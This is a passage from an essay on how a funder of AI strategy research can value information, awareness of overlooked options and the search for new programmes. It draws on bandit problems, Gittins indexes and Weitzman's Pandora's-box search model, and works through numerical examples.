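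*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), a related paper, considers people who refine their values. It finds that this refinement has substantial expected benefits even in games of extreme conflict, where the usual guarantee about the value of information can fail.

### Quiggin's constant sum

None of this shows how the value of awareness compares with the value of ordinary information. Quiggin compares them in a model with two equally likely states, such as sun and rain for a traveller packing for a trip. Packing for only one kind of weather gives a benefit of y* in that weather and 0 in the other, while the best balanced way of packing gives ȳ in both.

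A traveller who has thought only of sun packs only for sun, and gets y* half the time, or y*/2 on average. Someone who has thought of both but doesn't know which to expect packs for both and gets ȳ. Someone who also knows what the weather will be packs for that and gets y*. The gains at each step are:

Value of awareness = ȳ − y*/2

Value of information = y* − ȳ

When we add the values of awareness and information, ȳ cancels, so the sum is always y*/2. If y* is 2, the sum is 1, and ȳ determines only how much of it comes from awareness and how much from information.

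| Space in the bag | ȳ | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and rain gear compete one for one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| They compete partly | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| They don't compete | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows are Quiggin's two extremes. In the top row, the bag is full, so each unit of protection against rain replaces a unit of protection against sun. Thinking of rain doesn't improve the average result, but a forecast is worth 1. In the bottom row, there is room for everything, so a traveller who has thought of rain can prepare for it without giving anything up. Thinking of rain is then worth 1, and a forecast adds nothing. The model can only approach this extreme, because packing for rain must mean giving up at least a little to explain why the unaware traveller doesn't do it. The middle row is between the extremes, and the benefits in sun and rain can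 be any two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4.

The result extends to any number of states. Let pₛ be the probability of state s, and yₛ* the best payoff attainable in it. A fully informed person gets Σₛ pₛyₛ* on average. Quiggin assumes that a minimally aware person has thought of only one state, and that the probability of its being state s is also pₛ. She gets yₛ* only if she has thought of state s and it occurs, which has a probability of pₛ². Her average is therefore Σₛ pₛ²yₛ*, and the difference is:

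Value of awareness + value of information = Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ)yₛ*

For the traveller, this sum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the probability of sun were 0.9, the sum would be only 0.36, because a traveller who had thought of just one kind of weather would usually have thought of the right one.

So a funder who finds little to gain from learning which listed state is true may still have much to gain from thinking of more states. For given probabilities and best payoffs, the less information is worth, the more awareness is worth. But Quiggin notes that the sum of the two values is constant "except for scale effects", so both may be low in a decision with small stakes.

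The result also depends on what unawareness means. Quiggin considers another interpretation, in which someone who overlooks the difference between sun and rain thinks only of ways of packing that work equally well in both. In the symmetrical example, this traveller already makes the best uninformed choice, so awareness is worth nothing. Steele and Stefánsson report that in Quiggin's framework, more risk-averse people gain more from awareness.

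The funder's choice between A and B doesn't fit Quiggin's model. Quiggin's choice sets are convex, so a person can mix any two options, but the funder can make only one grant. A also yields 100 even in a state the funder hasn't thought of, whereas the traveller who packs only for sun gets nothing in rain. Quiggin's formula would put the combined value of awareness and perfect information at 0.24 × 200 + 0.24 × 100 = 72, but the correct total is 60. A funder who had thought only of B working would choose B, with a true expected value of 50, and one who had thought only of B backfiring would choose A and get 100. With Quiggin's assumption about who has thought of what, the average is 80. Awareness is therefore worth 20, and perfect information adds 40. If a backfire yielded 0 instead of minus 50, the total would be 48, although the best payoff in each state would be the same.

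More importantly, the model doesn't cover actions that nobody has imagined. The traveller can already choose every way of packing, and awareness only helps them choose better. A search that finds Programme C adds an option, which may raise the best payoffs that determine the sum. In the earlier example, cutting B's upside to 90 reduced the value of perfect information about B by 40 units, to zero, but didn't change the value of the search for C. If the two values had a constant sum, the value of the search would have risen by 40 units.

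### How information can harm someone who is unaware

In Quiggin's model, information never has negative value, but *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that it can when a person is unaware of some events. This can happen even if she has the right probabilities for the events she is aware of and understands her actions and payoffs. What she becomes aware of may depend on the state of the world, so both becoming aware of something and remaining unaware of it can be evidence about that state. But she can't learn from remaining unaware, because she doesn't know there is anything to notice.

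The funder could lose money in this way. Suppose somebody has run a pilot of B, which shows whether the full programme will work. There is a 0.4 chance that the pilot succeeded, a 0.4 chance that it failed publicly and a 0.2 chance that it failed quietly. B's chance of working is still 0.4, so without further information the funder chooses A and gets 100.

A colleague now sends the funder a short note. If the pilot succeeded or failed publicly, journalists have written about it, and the colleague mentions that they have but not what they wrote. If it failed quietly, the colleague writes only that nobody has reported a failure. The funder has never considered that journalists might cover the pilot, and becomes aware of that possibility only if the note mentions them.

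If the note mentions journalists, the funder concludes that success and public failure are equally likely. B is then worth 75, so the funder stays with A. If the funder instead reads that nobody has reported a failure, they rule out public failure and raise the probability of success to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. B now seems worth about 117, so the funder chooses it. But the funder receives this second note only when the pilot has failed quietly, so choosing B always yields −50. The expected result is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−50) = 70, which makes the free note worth −30.

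A funder who had thought about journalists would have realised that they would cover a success, and would have stayed with A, so the note would have been worth 0. The unaware funder makes the same kind of error as the person looking at the unmarked clock. Each version of the note seems to leave success possible, so the possible lessons overlap in the funder's mind, which violates a condition of Good's theorem. The funder could have exposed the mistake by asking the colleague what the note would have said if the pilot had succeeded. Whether a true discovery can itself make decisions worse is a separate question.

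### What the theories leave to judgement

These theories let a funder include the chance and value of a surprise consistently in a decision model, and check that its present estimates already reflect any change of mind it expects. But the funder still has to supply the numbers, including how likely a discovery is and what it would be worth. Karni and Vierø point out that Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's initial probabilities for listed hypotheses either. The comparison is fair, but a bad estimate of the chance of discovery can be harder to correct. A few studies of Programme B may show that 0.4 was a bad estimate of its chance of working, but a funder who puts the chance of finding a Programme C at 0.1 may have to pay for many searches before learning whether that figure was too high.

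## Exploration bonuses for options already on the list

In the example so far, the funder makes only one grant and can learn about Programme B only by paying for separate research. A funder who makes a grant every year can also learn about B by funding it once and seeing whether it works. In the first year, this yields 50 fewer units on average, because B's mean is 50 and A would have yielded 100. But if B works, the funder can keep funding it and get 100 more units than A would yield in every later year.

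### The bandit problem

Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each option is an arm, and in each round the gambler pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. Pulling the arm that looks best so far is called exploiting, and pulling another arm to learn about it is called exploring. The gambler needs to explore enough to have a good chance of finding the best machine, without putting too much money into bad ones.

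*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) measures a policy by its regret, the expected loss from not always playing the best machine. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Many simple policies do much worse. If a funder gave one grant in ten to a randomly chosen programme forever, its regret would grow in proportion to the number of grants, because it would keep funding programmes it already knew to be poor.

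### Upper confidence bounds

One way to explore less as evidence accumulates is to add an exploration bonus to each arm's average payoff. After n trials of an arm in t rounds, the best-known rule of this kind gives the arm the following score:

Score = average payoff so far + √((2 ln t) / n)

In Cesa-Bianchi's *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, the gambler plays each machine once, then always plays the machine with the highest score. A machine's bonus shrinks each time the gambler plays it and slowly grows while the gambler plays others. After ten rounds, the bonus is 2.15 for a machine played once and 0.96 for one played five times.

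The score is called an upper confidence bound because it is a deliberately high estimate of the arm's mean payoff, and the true mean is very unlikely to exceed it. Choosing the arm with the highest score is sensible because the gambler gets a good payoff if the arm is good, and the trial brings the estimate down if it isn't.

The rule assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the funder has to rescale them. If minus 50 becomes 0 and 200 becomes 1, A's sure 100 becomes 0.6. Suppose B is a programme that backfires. A funder who starts with A and follows the rule for ten years will fund B in the second, fifth and ninth years, and lose 150 units compared with A each time. If one trial reveals B's type, the second and third trials are wasted. The rule still requires them because it is designed for noisy payoffs, where one bad result may be bad luck.

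The rule's mathematical guarantee is also of little use to this funder. For two arms whose means differ by Δ, Auer and colleagues prove that regret after t rounds is at most (8 ln t)/Δ + 4.3Δ, with the last constant rounded. With Δ at 0.6, the limit after ten rounds is about 33, but choosing the worse arm every time would lose only 6. The limit doesn't fall below this worst case until about round 110. Their experiments ran for 100,000 rounds, but most funders will never make 110 yearly grants.

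### The Gittins index

The Gittins index uses what the funder already believes about B. To calculate it, we need a discount factor, which is the value of a unit next year relative to a unit now. With a discount factor of 0.9, 100 units every year forever are worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 units today. The factor can also represent the chance that the funder will still be making grants next year.

An arm's index is the sure yearly payoff at which the funder is indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the arm first, with the freedom to switch to the sure payoff later. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

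Let g be the sure payoff and γ the discount factor, and suppose that one trial reveals B's type. Taking the sure payoff from the start is worth g/(1 − γ). If the funder tries B, there is a 0.4 chance that it works and yields 200 every year. There is a 0.6 chance that it yields minus 50 once, after which the funder takes g every year. The funder is indifferent when:

g/(1 − γ) = 0.4 × 200/(1 − γ) + 0.6 × (−50 + γg/(1 − γ))

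Solving for g gives:

g = (80 − 30(1 − γ)) / (1 − 0.6γ)

A's index is 100, because its payoff is certain. The funder should therefore try B if B's index is above 100.

| Discount factor | Index of B | Total from funding A every year | Total from trying B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 167 | 1,000 | 1,310 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 200 | 190 |

Trying B gives up 50 units in the first year and gains 0.4 × 100 = 40 units in each later year, which is the value of perfect information from the original problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later years together count as much as nine undiscounted years, so the trial raises the total by 9 × 40 − 50 = 310 units. With a discount factor of 0.5, they count as only one year, and the trial lowers the total by 10 units. The break-even discount factor is about 0.56. If the factor is 0, so that only this year matters, the formula gives 50, which is B's mean.

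Gittins proved that always choosing the arm with the highest index is the best possible policy if the arms are independent and only the chosen arm changes. This surprised people, because the funder can work out each arm's index without looking at the other arms. Scully and Terenin retell a story in which an eminent mathematician, asked how he would respond to news that the bandit problem had been solved, says it is not the kind of problem that can be solved.

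Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins index for multiarmed bandits*, gives an intuitive proof and also shows that the best achievable total is a submodular function of the available projects, so a new project adds less the more projects there already are. Suppose the funder, with a discount factor of 0.9, also learns of Programme E, which has the same odds and payoffs as B but succeeds or fails independently. The funder tries B first, then E if B backfires, and returns to A if both do. The total rises from 1,310 to about 1,477, so E adds about 167 units, compared with 310 for B. E adds less because the funder needs it only if B backfires, and then has to wait a year for it.

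### Interventions with little evidence behind them

Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, applies similar reasoning to charity. Many donors prefer interventions with strong evidence behind them, and Askell quotes a worry from the charity evaluator GiveWell that expected value calculations don't penalise poorly grounded estimates. A donor who followed such a calculation might give $1,000 to medical research on a wild guess that it would save two lives, rather than ruin a $1,000 suit to save one drowning child. Askell replies that evidence does matter, but that when two interventions look equally good, we should usually choose the one with less evidence behind it.

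The argument depends on what Askell calls resilience, which is how stable a credence, or degree of belief, is likely to be given new evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should give heads a probability of 0.5, and so should someone who has flipped it a million times and seen about half heads. If the coin then lands heads five times in a row, the first person should change their credence a lot and the second hardly at all. A test is more likely to change what people do when their credences are less resilient.

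In Askell's main example, a doctor chooses among three drugs that each cost $100 per patient. Two are well tested and give patients five more years of life on average. The third, Drug C, has had only one trial, and the sceptical doctor thinks it equally likely to give two years or ten, an average of six. The doctor already prescribes Drug C, and a trial that would settle the question costs $5,000. If the trial shows that Drug C gives two years, the doctor will go back to the older drugs and each later patient will gain three years. The trial therefore adds an expected 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 years per future patient. Askell says the trial is a better use of money than treatment if there are more than 2,000 patients. By these figures the threshold is only 200, because $5,000 would otherwise buy 50 treatments with Drug C, which would add an expected 300 years in total.

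The six-year figure already accounts for the doctor's suspicion that most new drugs do little. Askell gives Drug C extra weight because of what we would learn from a trial. A donor who simply believed the one exciting result would be making a different mistake.

Low resilience alone isn't enough, though. In the earlier case where B yields only 90 when it works, its index is about 72 with a discount factor of 0.9, and it can't exceed 90 however patient the funder is or however easily their beliefs about B might change. Askell recognises this, saying that exploring is especially cost-effective when there is a lot of uncertainty about the intervention, certainty would bring large benefits that people can collect repeatedly, and the information costs little money and causes little delay. *Prioritization when size matters*, an EA Forum post, similarly advises donors to choose what to investigate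 by how good it looks and how much their assessment might change, since a great opportunity may absorb a lot of money.

Askell only tentatively endorses the modest conclusion that people should explicitly include the value of information when they assess interventions. GiveWell now does this on a large scale. According to its *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*, GiveWell made 18 grants in 2025, totalling about $39 million, specifically to get information that would improve later funding decisions. One funded project tests variations on cash transfers.

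### Arms that nobody has tried or named

The upper-confidence-bound formula is undefined for a slot machine that nobody has played, because the bonus involves dividing by n, the number of times the machine has been played, which is 0. In practice, people treat the bonus as infinite, which is why the procedure begins by playing every machine once. That is reasonable for ten machines, but a funder with 200 ideas and one grant a year would need 200 years to try each one once, and would never finish if the supply of ideas were endless.

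The Gittins index can handle untried arms. B was untried in the calculation above, and the funder's initial probabilities were enough to give it an index of 167. But the funder can't assign such probabilities to a programme that nobody has described, so Programme C has no index until someone thinks of it. New arms can appear in some extensions of the bandit problem, but neither of the rules described here puts a value on finding one.

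Exploring in a bandit problem only tests options that are already on the list, so it differs from exploratory research. For example, a foundation could pilot every proposal it receives without ever looking for one that nobody has sent.

### Whether AI strategy resembles a bandit

*The Funder's Meta-Problem* simulates a funder's choice among ten programmes as a bandit problem, where each programme is an arm with uncertain effects. It acknowledges that this is a broad simplification, since a real programme may work for one population but not another. AI strategy differs from a bandit in more basic ways.

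A gambler sees what each pull pays, but someone who funds a programme to prevent an AI catastrophe may never learn whether it made a difference, because if no catastrophe happens, perhaps none would have happened anyway. When the funder can learn nothing from trying B, B's index falls to its mean of 50 and there is no reason to explore.

The best reply is that the funder needs only a good enough sign of the final payoff. Suppose that funding B once produces a sign that is right 80% of the time, such as whether officials adopt a proposal, and that the funder never learns anything more. We saw that a study this accurate is worth 14 units to a funder making one grant. Over later years that count as nine, it is worth 126 units, so after the initial loss of 50 the trial gains 76. If the sign is right only 60% of the time, it can't change the funder's choice, and the trial loses 50. The objection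 is therefore strongest where even the intermediate signs are ambiguous, for example because officials may adopt a proposal that turns out to be harmful.

Feedback can also come from outside the programme. Bandit theorists study problems in which payoff and feedback are separate, such as spam filtering where the operator can find out whether an email was spam only by paying a person to check. A funder can likewise pay for an evaluation. Slow feedback is less damaging than one might expect. If B's result takes ten years to arrive and the funder goes back to A in the meantime, trying B still gains about 89 units. However, a funder who expects the important decisions about AI to come sooner can't count on having ten years.

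Irreversible trials are a more serious difficulty. The index of 167 applies only if the funder can return to A after a backfire. Suppose a backfire permanently discredits the funder, so that it can never fund A again and loses 50 units every year. B's index then drops to its mean of 50, leaving no exploration bonus. A funder that gave B extra weight merely because it was uncertain would choose a trial worth 500 units on average over continuing with A for 1,000.

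But this problem comes from using bandit models carelessly, not from the models themselves. Scully and Terenin's version of the Gittins index allows for states that end the whole process, and for options that the decision maker inspects in stages. The funder could spend the first year's grant on a study that shows whether B would backfire, and fund B only if it wouldn't. Even if the study has no direct benefit, this two-stage version of B has an index of about 157, well above A's 100. Bostrom's advice to keep analysing and avoid irrevocable action follows the same logic. But this approach works only as far as a study can replace a trial, and some harms may show up only when somebody runs the programme.

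Finally, the arms in AI strategy are not independent. Two governance programmes may both depend on whether governments listen to outside advice, and a change in how fast AI improves could affect almost everything on the list. Suppose Programme E works exactly when B does. If B backfires and the funder then tries E because E's index was originally 167, the funder is certain to lose another 50 units. If E instead works exactly when B doesn't, the funder also learns from a trial of B whether to switch to E, and B's index doesn't include that benefit.

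Recalculating every index after each result fixes the first mistake, because B's failure would then lower the funder's estimate of E. Auer and colleagues note that their guarantee for the upper-confidence-bound rule still holds when payoffs on different arms are dependent. Scully and Terenin report that policies based on the Gittins index often perform very well on correlated problems, though they are no longer the best possible.

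These replies don't help with the second mistake. In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) study bandits whose arms share a structure, so that pulling one gives information about others. They show that rules based on optimistic estimates can be far from optimal, even in simple cases. It is sometimes best to pull an arm that is known to give low rewards, because the result reveals a lot about the other arms. An optimistic rule won't do this once there is strong evidence that the arm is inferior.

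Much AI strategy research is like that arm. A forecast of how quickly AI will automate its own development may do no good by itself but change the estimated value of a dozen programmes. A funder who ranked projects by separate indexes would put the forecast last, with an index of 0. The ordinary value-of-information calculation can value the forecast properly because it counts every later choice the forecast might change. But the funder then has to consider all the programmes together, and loses the simplicity that made an index attractive.

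## Pricing the search for options not yet on the list

The search that might find Programme C can have an index, even though C itself has none until somebody describes it. To compare searching with funding a known programme, the funder needs to estimate what a round of search costs, how often a round succeeds and what the finds are worth. Economists developed this method for people looking for jobs, low prices or new technologies.

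### The reservation value of a search

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each box holds a prize, and she knows the odds of what it is worth and the fee for opening the box. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

The solution gives each box a reservation value, which is the value of the best known option at which opening the box just stops being worth the fee. If x is the unknown prize and c is the fee, and we ignore delays, the reservation value z satisfies:

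c = E[max(0, x − z)]

The right-hand side is the expected improvement over an option worth z. Pandora should open the boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stop once she holds a prize worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

The funder can treat a round of search as a box. Suppose a round costs 10 units and has a 0.1 chance of finding Programme C, worth 400. Then:

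10 = 0.1 × (400 − z), so z = 300

The funder's best known option, Programme A, is worth 100. This is less than the reservation value of 300, so the funder should search. If the chance of success were below one in thirty, the reservation value would be below 100 and the funder should fund A without searching.

The funder can expect to net the same 300 by searching until it finds C. That takes ten rounds on average, which cost 100 units, and C is worth 400. Weitzman points out that a box's reservation value always equals the value of searching through an endless supply of identical boxes.

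A funder can use the reservation value to decide whether to search, but the amount it gains depends on how many rounds it can pay for. One round gains 30 − 10 = 20 units on average. The option of up to five rounds is worth about 82 units, and the option of unlimited rounds is worth 200. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more report can use the one-round figure, but a funder deciding whether to set up a research group needs a figure closer to the other two.

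Reservation values favour long shots. The three searches below each cost 10 per round and find 40 units' worth of programmes on average:

| Chance of success | Value of the find | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 300 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The quality of the less successful finds doesn't affect the reservation value. If every round that missed C turned up a programme worth 250, the reservation value would still be 300. A funder holding A would be glad to find such a programme, but would keep searching for C.

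In Weitzman's example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a commodity. Developing the alpha process costs 15, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. With interest at 10 per cent per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega 19.7. But the department should develop omega first, because a success would end the search and alpha would still be available after a failure. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

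The advantage is small, and it disappears if the department can develop only one process, in which case it should choose alpha. A funder that can pay for only one research project should likewise compare the projects' expected gains rather than their reservation values.

### Leads that need testing

In Weitzman's model, Pandora knows about every box from the start, and he lists "randomly generated new opportunities" among the things the model leaves out. Treating a round of search as a box avoids this problem when each option it finds is ready to fund, but strategy research often produces only a promising idea that somebody still has to investigate.

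*Optimal Search and Discovery* (Greminger, 2019) models a shopper who initially knows of only a few phones. The shopper can buy a phone they have inspected, inspect one they have heard of, or try to discover more. Each action has its own reservation value, and the best policy is always to take the action with the highest value.

Suppose half of the funder's search rounds produce a lead, and a test costing 20 shows that one lead in five is worth 400 and the rest are worth nothing. The reservation value of testing a lead is 400 − 20/0.2 = 300. For a round of search that costs 10, the reservation value now has to allow for the cost of the test:

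10 = 0.5 × [0.2 × (400 − z) − 20], so z = 200

A funder holding A should therefore search, and should test each lead before looking for another, because the reservation value of testing a lead (300) is higher than that of searching (200). If the test cost 40 instead, the reservation value of searching would fall to 100, and the funder would have no reason to start. The value of searching depends on the test here, as it did for Programme D, where the search was worthless without one.

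In this example, making each round of search 1 unit cheaper raises the reservation value of searching by 10, while making each test 1 unit cheaper raises it by only 5, because half the rounds produce nothing to test. Greminger proves a related result for shoppers who discover products one at a time. Once there are enough products to find, making discovery easier helps them more than making inspection easier.

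### Search as an arm with its own index

In these models the search ends with a single choice. Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for “Arms”*, instead study someone who chooses again in every period, like the funder who makes a grant each year. In each period, the decision maker either pulls a known arm or searches for new ones. Searching has a cost and adds a random set of new arms, which may be empty. The decision maker can choose which known arm to pull, but can't aim the search at a particular unknown one.

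Their solution treats search as another arm. Every known programme has its Gittins index, the sure yearly payoff that would be just as attractive. To calculate an index for search, we imagine a separate project that begins with a search. After that, the funder may use whatever programmes the search has found or search again, but may not use any programme it already had. It can abandon the project at any time. The index is the highest average payoff the funder can get from the project:

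Search index = max (expected discounted payoffs, minus search costs) / (expected discounted number of years)

Both quantities cover the period from the first search until the funder abandons the project. The maximum is taken over both when to abandon it and how to use the finds. Fershtman and Pavan show that the funder should abandon the project as soon as the current search index and the indexes of everything the project has brought in are all no higher than the search index was at the start. This addresses the apparent circularity in the definition, which arises because using the finds well includes deciding when to search again.

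Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and a year of searching costs 10 units and leaves no money for a grant. There is a 0.1 chance of finding C, which yields 400 units in every later year. If the search succeeds, the funder keeps C forever. If it fails, the funder is back where it started, so for this calculation the project ends after one year. All later years together count as nine, so:

Search index = (−10 + 0.1 × 9 × 400) / (1 + 0.1 × 9) = 350 / 1.9 ≈ 184

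With the same discount factor, the index is 167 for an untried Programme B and 100 for A. The funder should therefore search until it finds C. This gives an expected total of about 1,842 units, compared with 1,310 from trying B first and never searching. For an impatient funder with a discount factor of 0.5, the search index is only 27, and the funder should fund A every year.

Fershtman and Pavan prove that, if the arms are independent, the best policy is always to choose whichever has the highest index, whether that is a known arm or the search. Of the options already on the menu, only the one with the highest index then affects the decision to search. If the funder learned that B works, B's index would rise to 200 and the funder should stop searching. But adding ten programmes with indexes below 184 would not change the decision.

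A research group that became better at finding modest improvements on A would also give this funder no extra reason to search. If half the failed searches turned up a programme worth 150 a year, the search index would stay at 184, because the funder would rather search again than settle for 150.

Many choices that open up further choices have no index, so it isn't obvious that search should have one. Fershtman and Pavan give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. Arm 1 pays 1,000 the first time and afterwards either 1 or 10 every time, with equal probability. Arm 2 can pay either 100 once or 11 every time, and the choice between them is permanent. The best policy is to start with arm 1. If arm 1 then pays 10, the decision maker should take the 100 from arm 2 and return to arm 1. If it pays 1, they should take the 11s. The best way to use arm 2 depends on what happened with arm 1, so no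 number calculated for arm 2 alone can be enough. Search avoids this problem because the options it finds are ordinary arms, and the best order in which to try them doesn't depend on what else is available.

But a newly found programme might not be an ordinary arm. The funder may have to make a permanent choice between running it as a one-off campaign and running it as a standing institution, which would raise the same problem as arm 2. In a supplement, Fershtman and Pavan extend their result to permanent commitments, but only if the value of committing to an option, once positive, never falls as the decision maker learns more about it. A programme that looks good but may later prove harmful doesn't meet this condition, unless the funder has to finish testing it before committing.

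### When searching gets harder or easier

So far, every search has had the same chance of success. Fershtman and Pavan call such a search technology stationary. They show that if the technology is stationary or improving, a funder that passes over an option to search never needs to return to it. When the funder chose to search, searching had a higher index than programme A or B. Neither programme has changed since then, and searching is at least as attractive as before, so it still has a higher index than either.

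If searching gets harder, the old options are only on hold. Suppose the chance of finding C halves with each search, perhaps because the researchers start with the most promising places:

| Search | Chance of finding C | Search index |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 184 |
| Second | 0.05 | 117 |
| Third | 0.025 | 65 |

The funder should search once, because 184 is higher than B's 167. If the search fails, it should try B. If B backfires, it should search a second time, because 117 is higher than A's 100. If the second search also fails, it should go back to A and stay there.

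Each index in this table comes from the same formula as before, with only the chance of success changed. When a search technology is stationary or deteriorating, the funder can judge each search as if it were the last, without forecasting a long series of future searches.

The funder does need that forecast to value access to the search. With B untried and A available, that access is worth about 532 units if the chance of success stays at 0.1, but about 112 if that chance halves each time. The first search has an index of 184 in both cases.

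Judging each search as if it were the last can be a serious mistake when searching gets easier with practice. Suppose the first year of searching can't find anything, but teaches the researchers enough to give them a 0.2 chance of finding C in each later year. Taken alone, the first year loses 10 units. But its search index is about 227, higher than in any of the earlier examples, because it makes the later searches possible. A funder who required each project in a young research field to have a positive expected return on its own would never pay for that first year.

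### How many new arms to try

In a related problem, the supply of untried arms is endless and the only downside to trying a new one is the risk of a poor payoff. *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* (Berry, Chen and colleagues, 1997) studies arms that either succeed or fail on each trial. An untried arm's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision maker has n trials and wants as few failures as possible.

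We can see roughly how many arms to try by imagining that one trial of each is enough to identify the best. If the decision maker tries c arms, about half of those first trials fail. The best of the c arms fails about once in every c + 1 trials, so using it for the rest of the time produces about n/c more failures. The total is roughly:

c/2 + n/c

The expected number of failures is lowest when c, the number of arms tried, is √(2n), where n is the number of trials. For 50 trials, that means trying ten arms and expecting about ten failures. Quadrupling the trials to 200 only doubles these numbers, to 20 arms and about 20 failures.

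Real trials are less informative, so no strategy can have a failure rate lower than about √(2/n) over n trials. Berry and colleagues describe simple strategies with failure rates of at most about 2/√n. One is to drop each arm at its first failure, but settle on any arm that succeeds √n times in a row. If √n arms have been tried without such a run, the decision maker returns to whichever did best. With 10,000 trials, this strategy uses at most 100 arms and fails about 200 times, compared with a minimum possible of about 141. Dropping every arm at its first failure and never settling is much worse. Its failure rate is about 1/ln n, which gives roughly 1,100 failures in 10,000 trials.

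The right number of arms to try also depends on how common good ones are. Wang, Audibert and Munos (2008), in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, describe this with a parameter β. The chance that a new arm's average payoff is within a small distance ε of the best possible is proportional to ε^β, so a larger β means near-best arms are scarcer. The equal chances in Berry and colleagues' model correspond to β = 1.

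If the decision maker tries K arms, the best of them typically falls short of the ideal by about K^(−1/β) on every trial. Over n trials this costs n × K^(−1/β), while trying the K arms costs an amount proportional to K. The two costs balance when K is about n^(β/(1+β)). The table ignores constant factors and assumes that the best possible arm always pays the maximum:

| β | Rough chance that a new arm is within 0.1 of the best | Arms to try in 100 trials | Arms to try in 10,000 trials |
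|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.46 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 32 | 1,000 |

Wang and colleagues recommend fewer arms, about n^(β/2), when β is below 1 and even the best arm sometimes yields less than the maximum reward.

Scarcer good arms justify trying more arms in the bandit problem, whereas a lower chance of finding C reduces the reservation value of searching. The results differ because the funder can fall back on Programme A. In the bandit problem, every alternative comes from the same pool, so the decision maker has to try more arms to find a good one when good arms are scarce. The funder should also expect to need more searches as good programmes become scarcer, but searching stops being worthwhile once scarcity makes those searches cost more than the improvement over A is worth.

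A funder that doesn't know how many grants it will make can add arms gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest trying a new arm whenever the number tried so far falls below the target for the current date. With a β of 1 and no constant factor, the funder would try something new with its 1st, 2nd, 5th, 10th, 17th and 26th grants, and so on. It would never stop looking for new programmes, but it would look less often over time. This addresses the problem of the funder with 200 ideas, who would have needed 200 years to try each one once.

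However, these rules need an estimate of β. *On Regret with Multiple Best Arms*, a 2020 paper on problems with too many options to try, notes that assuming a known chance of finding a near-best arm is often unrealistic. Scully and Terenin likewise emphasise that Pandora knows the odds for every box in advance. The trials also have to reveal how good an arm is, which is hard for programmes meant to prevent a catastrophe.

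### When a discovery changes the options already held

For AI strategy research, the most important limitation of Fershtman and Pavan's model is that it assumes programmes are independent. In the model, the funder revises its estimate of a known programme only by trying that programme, and searching can only add new programmes. But a crucial consideration changes the funder's estimates of programmes it already has, often many at once.

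Suppose again that A has a 0.05 chance of a hidden harm that would make it worth −300, so its true expected value is 80. Suppose also that a research project costs 10 units, will find the harm if it exists, and has a 0.02 chance of finding C. If we count only new programmes, the project's reservation value is 400 − 10/0.02 = −100, and the funder should reject it. But with the research, the funder can expect 0.02 × 400 + 0.98 × 97.5, or about 103.5 units, where 97.5 is the expected value of checking A and switching to B if A is harmful. That is 23.5 more than the 80 units expected without the research, well above the project's cost of 10.

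The same omission can also make a search look too good. Suppose the funder will find C only if AI progress is fast, which has a 0.1 chance, and that A would be worth 350 in that case. If progress is slow, A is worth about 72, so its average value is still 100. Judged by the search's reservation value of 300, which is above that average, the funder should pay 10 units to search. But a successful search improves on A by only 50 units, so the average gain is 5 units and the funder loses an average of 5 after paying for the search.

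Some of the convenient results about the menu also fail. The value of checking A for a hidden harm depends on the value of the second-best programme, because the funder would switch to it. If B were worth 70 instead of 50, the check would be worth 18.5 units instead of 17.5, even though A would still be the best option beforehand. A funder expecting crucial considerations also shouldn't discard the programmes it has passed over, even if searching isn't getting harder. A funder that had forgotten about B could not have used the discovery that a similar programme had closed only to save money, which raised B's expected benefit from 50 to 125.

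Weitzman recognised the difficulty in 1979. Other things being equal, it seems better to open a box whose contents are strongly correlated with those of other boxes, because the searcher also learns about the others. But he saw no easy way to turn this into a simple rule.

*Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2019) shows how hard the general problem is. A searcher opens boxes to find a low price and knows the correlations between prices only from a sample of past cases. The prices in the first few boxes might encode the location of the cheapest one. If the code is arbitrary, the searcher can't learn it from any reasonable number of cases, so no practical method can come close to the best policy.

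Chawla and colleagues set an easier target: the best policy that fixes the order of the boxes in advance and decides only when to stop. An efficient method can keep the total cost within 9.22 times that policy's cost. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) later adapted Weitzman's rule to this kind of problem. But these guarantees are for minimising total cost, whereas the funder wants to maximise the value of what it finds minus the cost of searching. For that version, Chawla and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of what even the best predetermined set of boxes would achieve.

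I don't think these negative results should discourage a funder with only a few programmes to compare, because they concern large problems in which the searcher has to learn the correlations from samples. A funder that is willing to estimate how a discovery would affect A, B and C can write out the cases and add them up, as in the examples above. It can't just calculate a separate number for each option and choose the highest.

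### What a funder can still use

The comparison behind the reservation value still works for a single round if the funder counts every option the research might affect:

Value of one round = E[value of the best option afterwards] − value of the best option now − cost

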